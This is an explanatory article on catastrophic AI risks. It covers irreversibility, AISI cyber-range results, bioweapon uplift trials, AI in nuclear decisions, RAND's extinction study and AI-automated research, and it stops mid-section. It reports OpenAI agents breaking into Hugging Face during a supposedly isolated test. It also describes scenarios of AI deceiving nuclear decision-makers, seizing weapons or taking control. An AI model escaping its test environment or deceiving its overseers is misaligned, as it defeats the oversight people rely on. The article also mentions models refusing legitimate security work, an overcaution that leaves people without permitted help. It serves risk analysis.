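# Catastrophic AI Risks over the Next Few Decades: Timing and Irreversibility

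## What makes an AI catastrophe irreversible

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field and set of techniques that give computers abilities such as understanding language, recognising images, writing software and making plans. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause harm far beyond the scale of ordinary accidents and crimes, such as mass death, economic ruin or the loss of human control over the future. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and policy scholars study this risk and disagree widely about how likely it is.

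An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing an action, using tools such as a web browser, examining the result and continuing with little human direction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters each set their own test for AGI, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that the term is poorly defined and that AI could change society enormously without reaching human-level abilities. A catastrophe doesn't require a highly autonomous system either, because one with little autonomy can still help a malicious user do severe damage, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*.

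How much harm an event does and whether the world can recover from it are separate questions. Recovery matters because societies usually learn from failures how to make things safer, as when engineers study a plane crash and change the aircraft. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an existential catastrophe would leave humanity no chance to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

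### Thresholds of harm

The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that scholars have no single precise definition of a global catastrophe, so each study sets its own threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples of such intangible harm.

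The researchers doubt that these thresholds are equivalent. In a note, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and they concede that some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easy to count. Their doubt seems justified, since a large hurricane can do $100 billion of damage and few people would consider that as bad as a million deaths. An expert in this study who calls a risk catastrophic could have either kind of event in mind.

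The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an accurate record on earlier questions) for two kinds of event. A major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A global catastrophe is one in which more than a tenth of the world's population at the start of a five-year period dies within that period. With about eight billion people alive, that is over 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. The median expert gave a major harm event a 62% chance by 2050 and, even if AI advances rapidly, gave a global catastrophe caused by AI a 5% chance by the same year.

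These thresholds concern the damage and, apart from "authoritarian lock-in" in the Delphi rubric, leave out what happens afterwards. Whether a disaster counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether the loss is permanent. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom included in this category both the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adopts Toby Ord's later wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A disaster that killed most people would fall outside that definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

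Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible. A simpler definition would count only extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that definition useful but too narrow, because people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that humans survive.

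### Practical irreversibility

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build on Verbruggen's 2013 definition, under which a change is irreversible if (1) its effects are long-lasting, (2) revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and (3) it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. Because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they also define a change in society as practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has occurred.

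Electricity passes the test because societies depend on it so heavily that trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, as health care and trade failed. It also shows that an irreversible change need not be bad. Nuclear weapons pass the test because the world knows how to make and use them and cannot unlearn it.

The same authors link the idea to lock-in, the strong path dependence that makes an established arrangement extremely hard to leave, and give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as an example. The keyboard is arguably a weak example by their own test. Any computer user can change the layout in a minute, but people have no reason to all change together. QWERTY has lasted because few people care to replace it, so it doesn't show whether a motivated group could.

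Practical irreversibility differs from severity, though writers often conflate the two. A heading in *The AI Risk Spectrum* equates higher-severity risks with irreversible mistakes, which is true of extinction but not of many other severe risks. Every death is irreversible, and in that sense so is every fatal road accident. Whether a catastrophe is irreversible therefore depends on whether one means the loss of lives, of the power grid, or of the survivors' ability to feed and govern themselves.

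Persistence is also different from irreversibility. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), a classification of harms for security work, has separate entries for reversibility and duration. It describes psychological harm such as trauma as partly reversible but often persistent, and it ranks ecological harm, such as the extinction of a species, first for irreversibility. Some definitions of catastrophe include duration but not reversibility. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes one of Bostrom's, which counts a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, even though such a depression could still end.

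Cost is the hardest of the three to separate from irreversibility, because Verbruggen's definition includes changes that are "extremely costly" to revoke. A country that rebuilds its cities after a war spends enormous sums, but it does recover. A costly change is practically irreversible only if no motivated group could pay to reverse it, or if reversing it would itself be a disaster, as removing electricity would be.

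Whether a change is practically irreversible also depends on the date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that advanced AI, if managed well, might undo changes that had seemed practically irreversible. A loss that no one can reverse in 2030 may therefore be reversible in 2080. Feedback can make a change harder to reverse if the system has passed a tipping point (a level of pressure beyond which it moves to a new state without further pushing) or shows hysteresis (the pressure must fall by more than it rose before the system returns to its old state). Because a practically irreversible loss may not be permanent, it is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, which requires permanence.

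### Three permanent endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints that would count as existential. They can overlap, and need not follow one another in any order.

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, because people live all over the planet, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and in some cases could adapt after their institutions had gone. Anyone who argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction therefore has to explain how it would reach the survivors too, not just how global institutions would fail.

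In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but permanently lose the organisation, technology and institutions that a viable civilisation needs. Civilisation could recover without restoring present-day states or machines. Two disasters with similar death tolls can differ in whether civilisation recovers, because one may permanently destroy the knowledge and coordination needed to rebuild.

Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People might remain numerous and prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment if people can still revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment overlaps with, but differs from, Ord's terrible but intact civilisation, because a comfortable world that nobody can steer is disempowered even if it is not terrible.

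Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to recover. The other two endpoints require a permanent loss among people who are still alive, which is difficult to establish. If civilisation collapsed in 2040 and had not recovered by 2140, an observer would have evidence of a century of failure, but civilisation could still recover in 2200. Sienicki and Sienicki advise researchers who measure non-recovery by a date to report it as non-recovery by that date. A claim of permanence needs a further argument for why recovery would remain impossible, e.g., because the survivors lack something essential that they can never replace, or because some authority can defeat every attempt. A low forecast is not enough, since a forecaster who gives recovery a 5% chance is uncertain about the outcome, and the collapse may still prove reversible.

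They also write the relation between catastrophe and permanent loss as an identity:

p(existential) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + p(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints after a catastrophe has happened. In a hypothetical case where a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 90%, this path adds one percentage point to existential risk. The final term covers outcomes that happen without a prior catastrophe, such as a slow loss of influence. Omitting it is equivalent to assuming it is zero.

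The identity also implies that Q, the chance of recovery given a catastrophe, can fall even as the world becomes safer, so Q alone is a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a new safeguard prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes in the example and none of the others. The chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5.5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe stays at 1%, but Q drops from 90% to about 82%. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own for these quantities.

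### Four test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on four hypothetical events.

| Event | Catastrophic for Saeri and colleagues | Major harm event for the Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people dead | Practically irreversible | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic that kills just over 10% of people within five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | The deaths, yes; social capacity, probably not | Only if recovery fails for good |
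| AI-driven cyberattack that costs $100 billion | On the line | Yes | No | Mostly not | No |
| Publication of a dangerous technique | No | No | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Bloodless but permanent dictatorship over the world | Yes, as intangible harm | No | No | Yes, by assumption | Yes |

The Black Death is a precedent for the pandemic. It may have killed a tenth of the world's population and a third of Europe's, but European civilisation did not collapse. The comparison is imperfect because most medieval Europeans lived close to the land that fed them, whereas modern food supply depends on logistics, which depends on communications, which depend on electricity. A failure in one can delay repairs in the others. Recovery still looks much more likely than permanent collapse, because most people would survive, along with most of the world's skills and records.

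A $100 billion cyberattack would be very large by present standards. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and Bales puts the cost of the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service at £92 million. Operators could still rebuild systems after such an attack, and governments could spread the cost over years. But if the attackers also published medical records or weapon designs, nobody could retrieve every copy, so the harm from the leak may be permanent.

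Publishing dangerous knowledge can be irreversible even before it causes any harm. Suppose someone uses an AI model to work out an easier way of making a pathogen and posts the method online. Nobody dies that day and no threshold is crossed, but once copies have spread, no group, however motivated, can recover them all. People can sometimes make the knowledge useless instead. A software patch may block a published method of cyberattack within days, whereas a vaccine takes longer to develop and must then reach billions of people. The publication is irreversible in both cases, but how much that matters depends on the defence available.

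The dictatorship kills no one and might even raise output, so it would be at the bottom of a ranking by deaths or dollars. Under Ord's definition, it belongs with extinction if it is dystopian and truly permanent. Whether it counts as disempowerment is less clear, because a dictator is human and retains influence, and Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence has to be distributed among people. It seems reasonable to read "humanity" as people at large, in which case permanent rule by one person would count. Although this case is the easiest to state, it is also the hardest to support, because its permanence is assumed here. An argument about a real regime would have to show why succession, revolt and outside pressure would all fail to end it.

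An event's severity therefore doesn't determine whether it is irreversible. The pandemic is the deadliest of the four events but is probably recoverable, while nobody can undo the publication, even though it does no immediate harm.

### Conditional threat models

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic or the dictatorship, so any argument about one concerns a world that does not exist yet. Bales uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He thinks an author can deal with uncertainty about the future either by assessing whether certain claims about it are plausible or by assuming those claims and asking what would follow.

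Bales explicitly assumes that power stays spread among many human institutions, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, and that AI agents multiply but none pursues a goal without limit and by radically unexpected means. He also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and more widely used. Under these assumptions, he argues, harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe. His premises exclude a future in which one AI system overpowers everyone within days, so his argument doesn't apply to it. Someone who thinks that future is likely could accept his whole argument and still think it omits the main danger.

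Researchers can assess some claims about the future instead of assuming them, but they still have to make other assumptions. Someone who extrapolates a trend assumes that it will continue, and someone who surveys experts assumes that they all picture the same future. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for ratings under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations", and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies in the second case. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about slow and rapid AI progress, and the median expert's probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high in the rapid case. Calculating an overall probability from these figures also requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

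Conditional arguments remain useful for planning. Bales compares them with NASA's practice of studying how a mission could go severely wrong. The engineers claim that a failure is plausible enough to explore or prevent, not that it will happen. The dispute then moves to the premises, where evidence can sometimes settle it.

The possible catastrophes fall into four groups, each with its own premises. Attacks and breakdowns include the malicious use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and the failure of systems that run essential services. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. In a lock-in of power and values, a small group would keep power, or a fixed set of aims would stay in force, and later generations could not change this. In gradual disempowerment, people would lose a similar amount of influence by handing work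 and decisions to AI in many small steps, with no decisive event at which anyone could have refused.

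## Attacks, weapons and infrastructure failure

Attacks and infrastructure failures require less further progress in AI than the other three groups of catastrophe, because a person can supply the intent or an operator can make the mistake, and the AI system only has to be good at part of the work. Even with a capable model, mass harm would occur only if the damage spread very widely and the people who normally contain such events failed to do so in time.

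### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks that kill people usually do so indirectly, by shutting down something they need, such as a hospital or a water supply. To cause mass harm, attackers would have to break into many such systems and do damage that the operators could not repair for weeks, but researchers have mostly measured how well attackers can break in.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and directs AI models to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the US company Anthropic, became the first to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed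 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI reported further results in May and December.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
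| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

A rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could easily be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, which the earlier version had not. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both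 trends. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI built it with a US security company, gave it stronger protections and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models began with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model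 solved it the first time AISI used it.

OpenAI, which makes both Astra models, had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September. On his website, Alex Goryachev quotes the company's statement that the model "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity" under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's tests, the model found two previously undocumented vulnerabilities.

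AISI's result has many caveats. Its staff had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the test network's standard protections. The network ran automated security software but had no human or AI team to respond to an intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

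AISI nevertheless calls its findings a lower bound on what the models can do. The two positions are compatible, because a larger budget or a human guide could make the attacker stronger, while a capable security team could make the target harder to breach. Evidence from real networks is more limited. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be taking an isolated test.

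As of late 2026, AI models can break into some protected networks cheaply and without help, but nobody has shown that they can disable many defended essential services at once and keep them down. Forecasts of financial damage are also well below what would threaten civilisation. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and $46 billion if it is slow. Many respondents expected fraud to drive much of the increase, so those losses would come from a vast number of separate crimes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage. Some experts in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* consider a takeover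 of the whole internet far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

To recover from a cyberattack, organisations have to isolate the affected machines and restore them from backups while keeping critical services running. The NCSC advises them to practise all of these steps. Recovery takes longer if the attackers destroy physical equipment such as large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Even then, engineers know how to replace it, and most of the world would probably still have the factories to do so.

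### Failure of AI-run infrastructure

Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker if the AI systems running it make mistakes. Forecasters in the same survey most often named such errors, along with cyberattacks, as the likely source of a major harm event. An error would cause mass harm only if the AI controlled equipment directly, the failure hit many operators at once, and their staff could not take over by hand.

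Shared models make simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose 20 electricity companies each face a 1% chance of a severe AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that all 20 fail in the same year is practically zero. If they all use one model and the fault lies in that model, the chance is 1%. Both cases average one company failure every five years, but with a shared model all 20 companies fail together, so none has spare power to send to its neighbours.

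The world already depends on a few providers for key computing services, so part of this condition holds today. How much direct control utilities have given to AI is less clear. The US Department of Energy describes a testbed, Mjölnir, on which utilities and their suppliers can compare how easily attackers manipulate different models and how the models perform when something else breaks. The testbed is meant to inform decisions about where AI can safely be used in energy systems, which suggests that many of those decisions have not yet been made.

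Older equipment makes both accidents and attacks harder to contain. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which covers the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the energy sector still runs many systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and that some cannot support modern security controls. The NCSC expects hostile states, probably including Russia and China, to mount repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant.

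After a failure, operators would switch off the faulty system and run the equipment manually, which works only while enough people remember how. A utility that dismissed its control-room staff years earlier would need to retrain people during a blackout, and hospital patients could die in the meantime. Despite this harm, the utility's dependence on the automated system would still be reversible, because people can relearn the skills.

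### Biological weapons

A biological attack with mass casualties requires a pathogen that spreads between people, someone with the skill and materials to produce and release it, and a public-health response that is too slow. AI mainly affects the skill. AISI found that the most advanced models far outscore PhD-level experts, who scored 38%, on written biology questions. It cautions that this knowledge falls far short of the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory. Laboratory work also requires manual technique and the ability to tell what has gone wrong, which written questions don't test.

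Hong and colleagues tested practical skill directly in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, either with AI models from mid-2025 or without them. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. After the trial, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the separate tasks, and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each. The interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances.

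So few participants succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing the full sequence. To detect a doubling from a 6.6% success rate, with the standard 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as took part. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

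Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes the tests and risks of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The two findings are compatible, because the trial tested novices using older models, while Anthropic judged what capable groups could achieve with a newer one. It remains uncertain how dangerous current models are, because Anthropic's finding is an expert judgement about its own product, and no published trial has measured what people achieve in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Repeating the trial with more participants, including some trained biologists, would narrow the uncertainty considerably.

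Developers can also refuse dangerous requests. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for Claude's help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research can also help in designing vaccines, so refusals sometimes hinder legitimate science. For now, an attack would still require people to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen.

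Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release. An epidemic ends when enough people are immune or when people avoid contact for long enough. It leaves power stations and farms intact but sickens or kills some of the people who run them, so recovery would depend on keeping enough essential workers healthy.

### AI in nuclear decisions

Nuclear war is the one route for which the means of mass killing already exist, in the form of more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries. RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI might lead to their use in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) sets out the three possibilities that RAND considered:

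- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch.
- AI deceives the people in that chain, either with messages about an adversary's intentions or with false technical data.
- An AI system gains control of the weapons without authorisation.

RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if governments brought AI into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorised access to it. Deception seems the hardest route to rule out, because an AI would not need access to launch systems. It could instead mislead someone who already has the authority to order a strike and may have only minutes to judge a warning.

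AI can raise the risk of nuclear war without having any role in launch decisions. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke outline six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could increase this risk. For example, an AI tool that helped one country locate another's missiles might give the second country a reason to fire early in a crisis.

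AISI's later cyber results don't overturn RAND's finding, because they come from a small simulated company, which has little in common with a nuclear command system. But they weaken any confidence based on what AI could do in early 2025. After a large nuclear war, recovery would depend first on food, because smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. Rebuilding the cities would take decades even if the survivors had enough food.

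### Could any of these routes kill everyone?

A RAND team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

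It judged that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit them all, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the dinosaurs, and the world has too few warheads to contaminate all its farmland. The threat from pathogens was less clear. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Attackers might in principle achieve almost total lethality, but they would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule out this scenario or say whether it was likely.

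RAND called only one method a true extinction threat, and it is not one of the four routes. Huge quantities of very potent greenhouse gases, made in secret, could heat the planet until nobody could live on it. RAND found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

The study did not treat cyberattack or infrastructure failure as separate means of extinction. Neither could plausibly kill everyone on its own, because many people grow their own food and could live without an electricity grid. But they could make another disaster worse by disabling hospitals during a pandemic or warning systems during a nuclear crisis. RAND recognised that combinations of methods are more dangerous than single ones, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

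None of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, and persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection. It would also have to keep working after the people who maintained it had died. That last requirement looks furthest from being met in 2026, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repair crews, and the infrastructure that supports them would almost certainly shut down during a collapse. Progress in general-purpose robots would therefore weaken RAND's reassurance more than further progress in answering biology questions would.

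In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that RAND used the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that won control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The group also objects that a far more intelligent system would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

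The objection is a good one against anyone who takes RAND to have shown that the existential risk is small, since a permanent loss of control would be existential even if everybody survived. It doesn't refute RAND's narrower claim that killing everyone directly is extremely hard. The Dutch example also involved more force than the objection suggests, because a large army had already invaded and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. RAND's hypothesis is easy to defend, however, because refuting it requires describing a *conclusive* threat, and a scenario could be quite plausible without meeting that standard.

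### Published models cannot be recalled

Most of the harms above would leave some possibility of recovery. The clearest irreversible step among these risks comes before the harm occurs, when a dangerous capability spreads beyond anyone's control.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests. It can refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models were already on the market, so the directive shows that a government can restrict a hosted model after release, and can lift the restriction later if it proves unnecessary.

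The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Publishing the weights is practically irreversible, like posting a dangerous technique online. If a thief published a hosted model's weights, the effect would be the same. Open-weight models also benefit users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it without fear that the provider will change it or shut it down.

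Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the general lag at about four months. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from tests of particular skills, where GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On full simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

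Defenders can use the lag to estimate when they need to be ready. If it held for GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models with similar cyber skills would appear between about January and April 2027. Haigh, using a lag of 4 to 6 months, also expects them during 2027. AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026, so an organisation that waited for it would have had one to four months left to prepare. OpenAI had disclosed the model's hacking abilities in August, and organisations that acted then would have had nearly four months more. A lag measured on past models may not hold for the next one, because a developer could decide not to publish its weights or could catch up sooner than expected.

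The same delay is much less useful in biology. A company can install an update or disconnect an old server within a few months, but a country can hardly build new vaccine factories in that time. If an open-weight model gave serious help with biological weapons, its release would become irreversible long before most countries had a defence.

### Whether defenders can keep up

The main reply to these worries is that defenders gain the same tools as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused legitimate work. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their own cloud systems for mistakes.

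The reply is strongest for software. A defender can use a model to check a program for flaws before release, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Chan and colleagues expect cyber risks and defenses to advance at the same speed, because both are largely digital. Defenders, unlike attackers, can also redesign the system under attack.

But a patch protects only the machines that receive it. Although AI can write one overnight, somebody still has to test it and install it on a machine that may be thirty years old. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take equipment offline if they cannot patch or monitor it. A hospital or power station can't always do that without interrupting its service. Forecasters who expected high cybercrime losses argued that old systems and human error leave defenders at a structural disadvantage.

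The reply is weaker for biological attacks. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but only the viruses spread by themselves. They add that the order of discoveries matters, because models that are capable in biology could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Governments can reduce the defenders' disadvantage by improving disease surveillance and keeping vaccine factories ready between outbreaks, but both take years of spending before anyone knows which disease they will be needed for.

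## Tipping points and the automation of AI research

The faster AI improves, the less time defenders have to prepare, and AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. Some researchers think this feedback loop could pass a tipping point, after which progress would keep accelerating with little further human effort. Testing that claim requires an exact definition of a tipping point and a measure of how much improvements in AI speed up AI research.

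### Thresholds, tipping points and hysteresis

Past a tipping point, feedback moves a system to a new state without further outside pressure. Bramson (2008) recounts in *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* that Morton Grodzins coined the term in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white families began to leave an American neighbourhood. Each departure raised that share, which prompted more families to leave.

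A plain threshold lacks this feedback. In many countries people gain the vote on their 18th birthday, but crossing that line sets off no further change. Rapid change doesn't imply a tipping point either. A car gains speed quickly while the driver presses the pedal, but it slows when the driver lets go. An ice sheet that has passed a tipping point may still take centuries to melt.

Some people use "tipping point" to mean a point of no return, but Bramson's formal definition does not require irreversibility because some systems can tip back. In his example, glaciers disappear as carbon dioxide rises and form again if it later falls far enough, possibly to below the level at which they vanished.

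Scientists often illustrate this gap with the equation

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, c is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero. With no pressure (c = 0), that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, while the one at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on top of a hill.

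Suppose the system starts near −1 and c rises slowly from zero. The resting state rises to about −0.58 as c approaches √(4/27), or about 0.385. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives this value and its negative as the limits between which two stable states exist. Once c passes 0.385, the lower resting state disappears, and x climbs to about 1.15 without any further increase in c. Bringing c back to zero doesn't undo the jump, because x then settles at 1. The system returns to its lower state only if c falls below about −0.385. Because of this hysteresis, reversing the jump takes a reduction in c of about 0.77, twice the increase that caused it.

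The jump is also irreversible if c can't be lowered to −0.385. That would be the case if c stood for something that can't be negative, such as the amount of a pollutant. One jump can also cause another. In *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019), a system that tips adds to the pressure on any system linked to it. With the numbers above, if the link were stronger than 0.385/2, or about 0.19, a jump from −1 to 1 would tip a second system that had been under no pressure.

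The equation illustrates hysteresis and is not a model of society. Nobody has measured c for the world's dependence on AI, or shown that a society has just two stable states. But the equation does separate three questions about any supposed tipping point: whether feedback would drive further change on its own, at what level this would start, and what it would take to reverse the change.

### The feedback loop

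The main candidate for a tipping point in AI is an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion isn't certain, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

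Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop: as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The researchers focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

If AI reaches expert level at research and costs no more to run than it does now, the automated research workforce could be very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write). On one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million working days of research every day, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.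 Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

### The returns to research

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, or r. In a simple model, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles software efficiency r times. AI labour is proportional to efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

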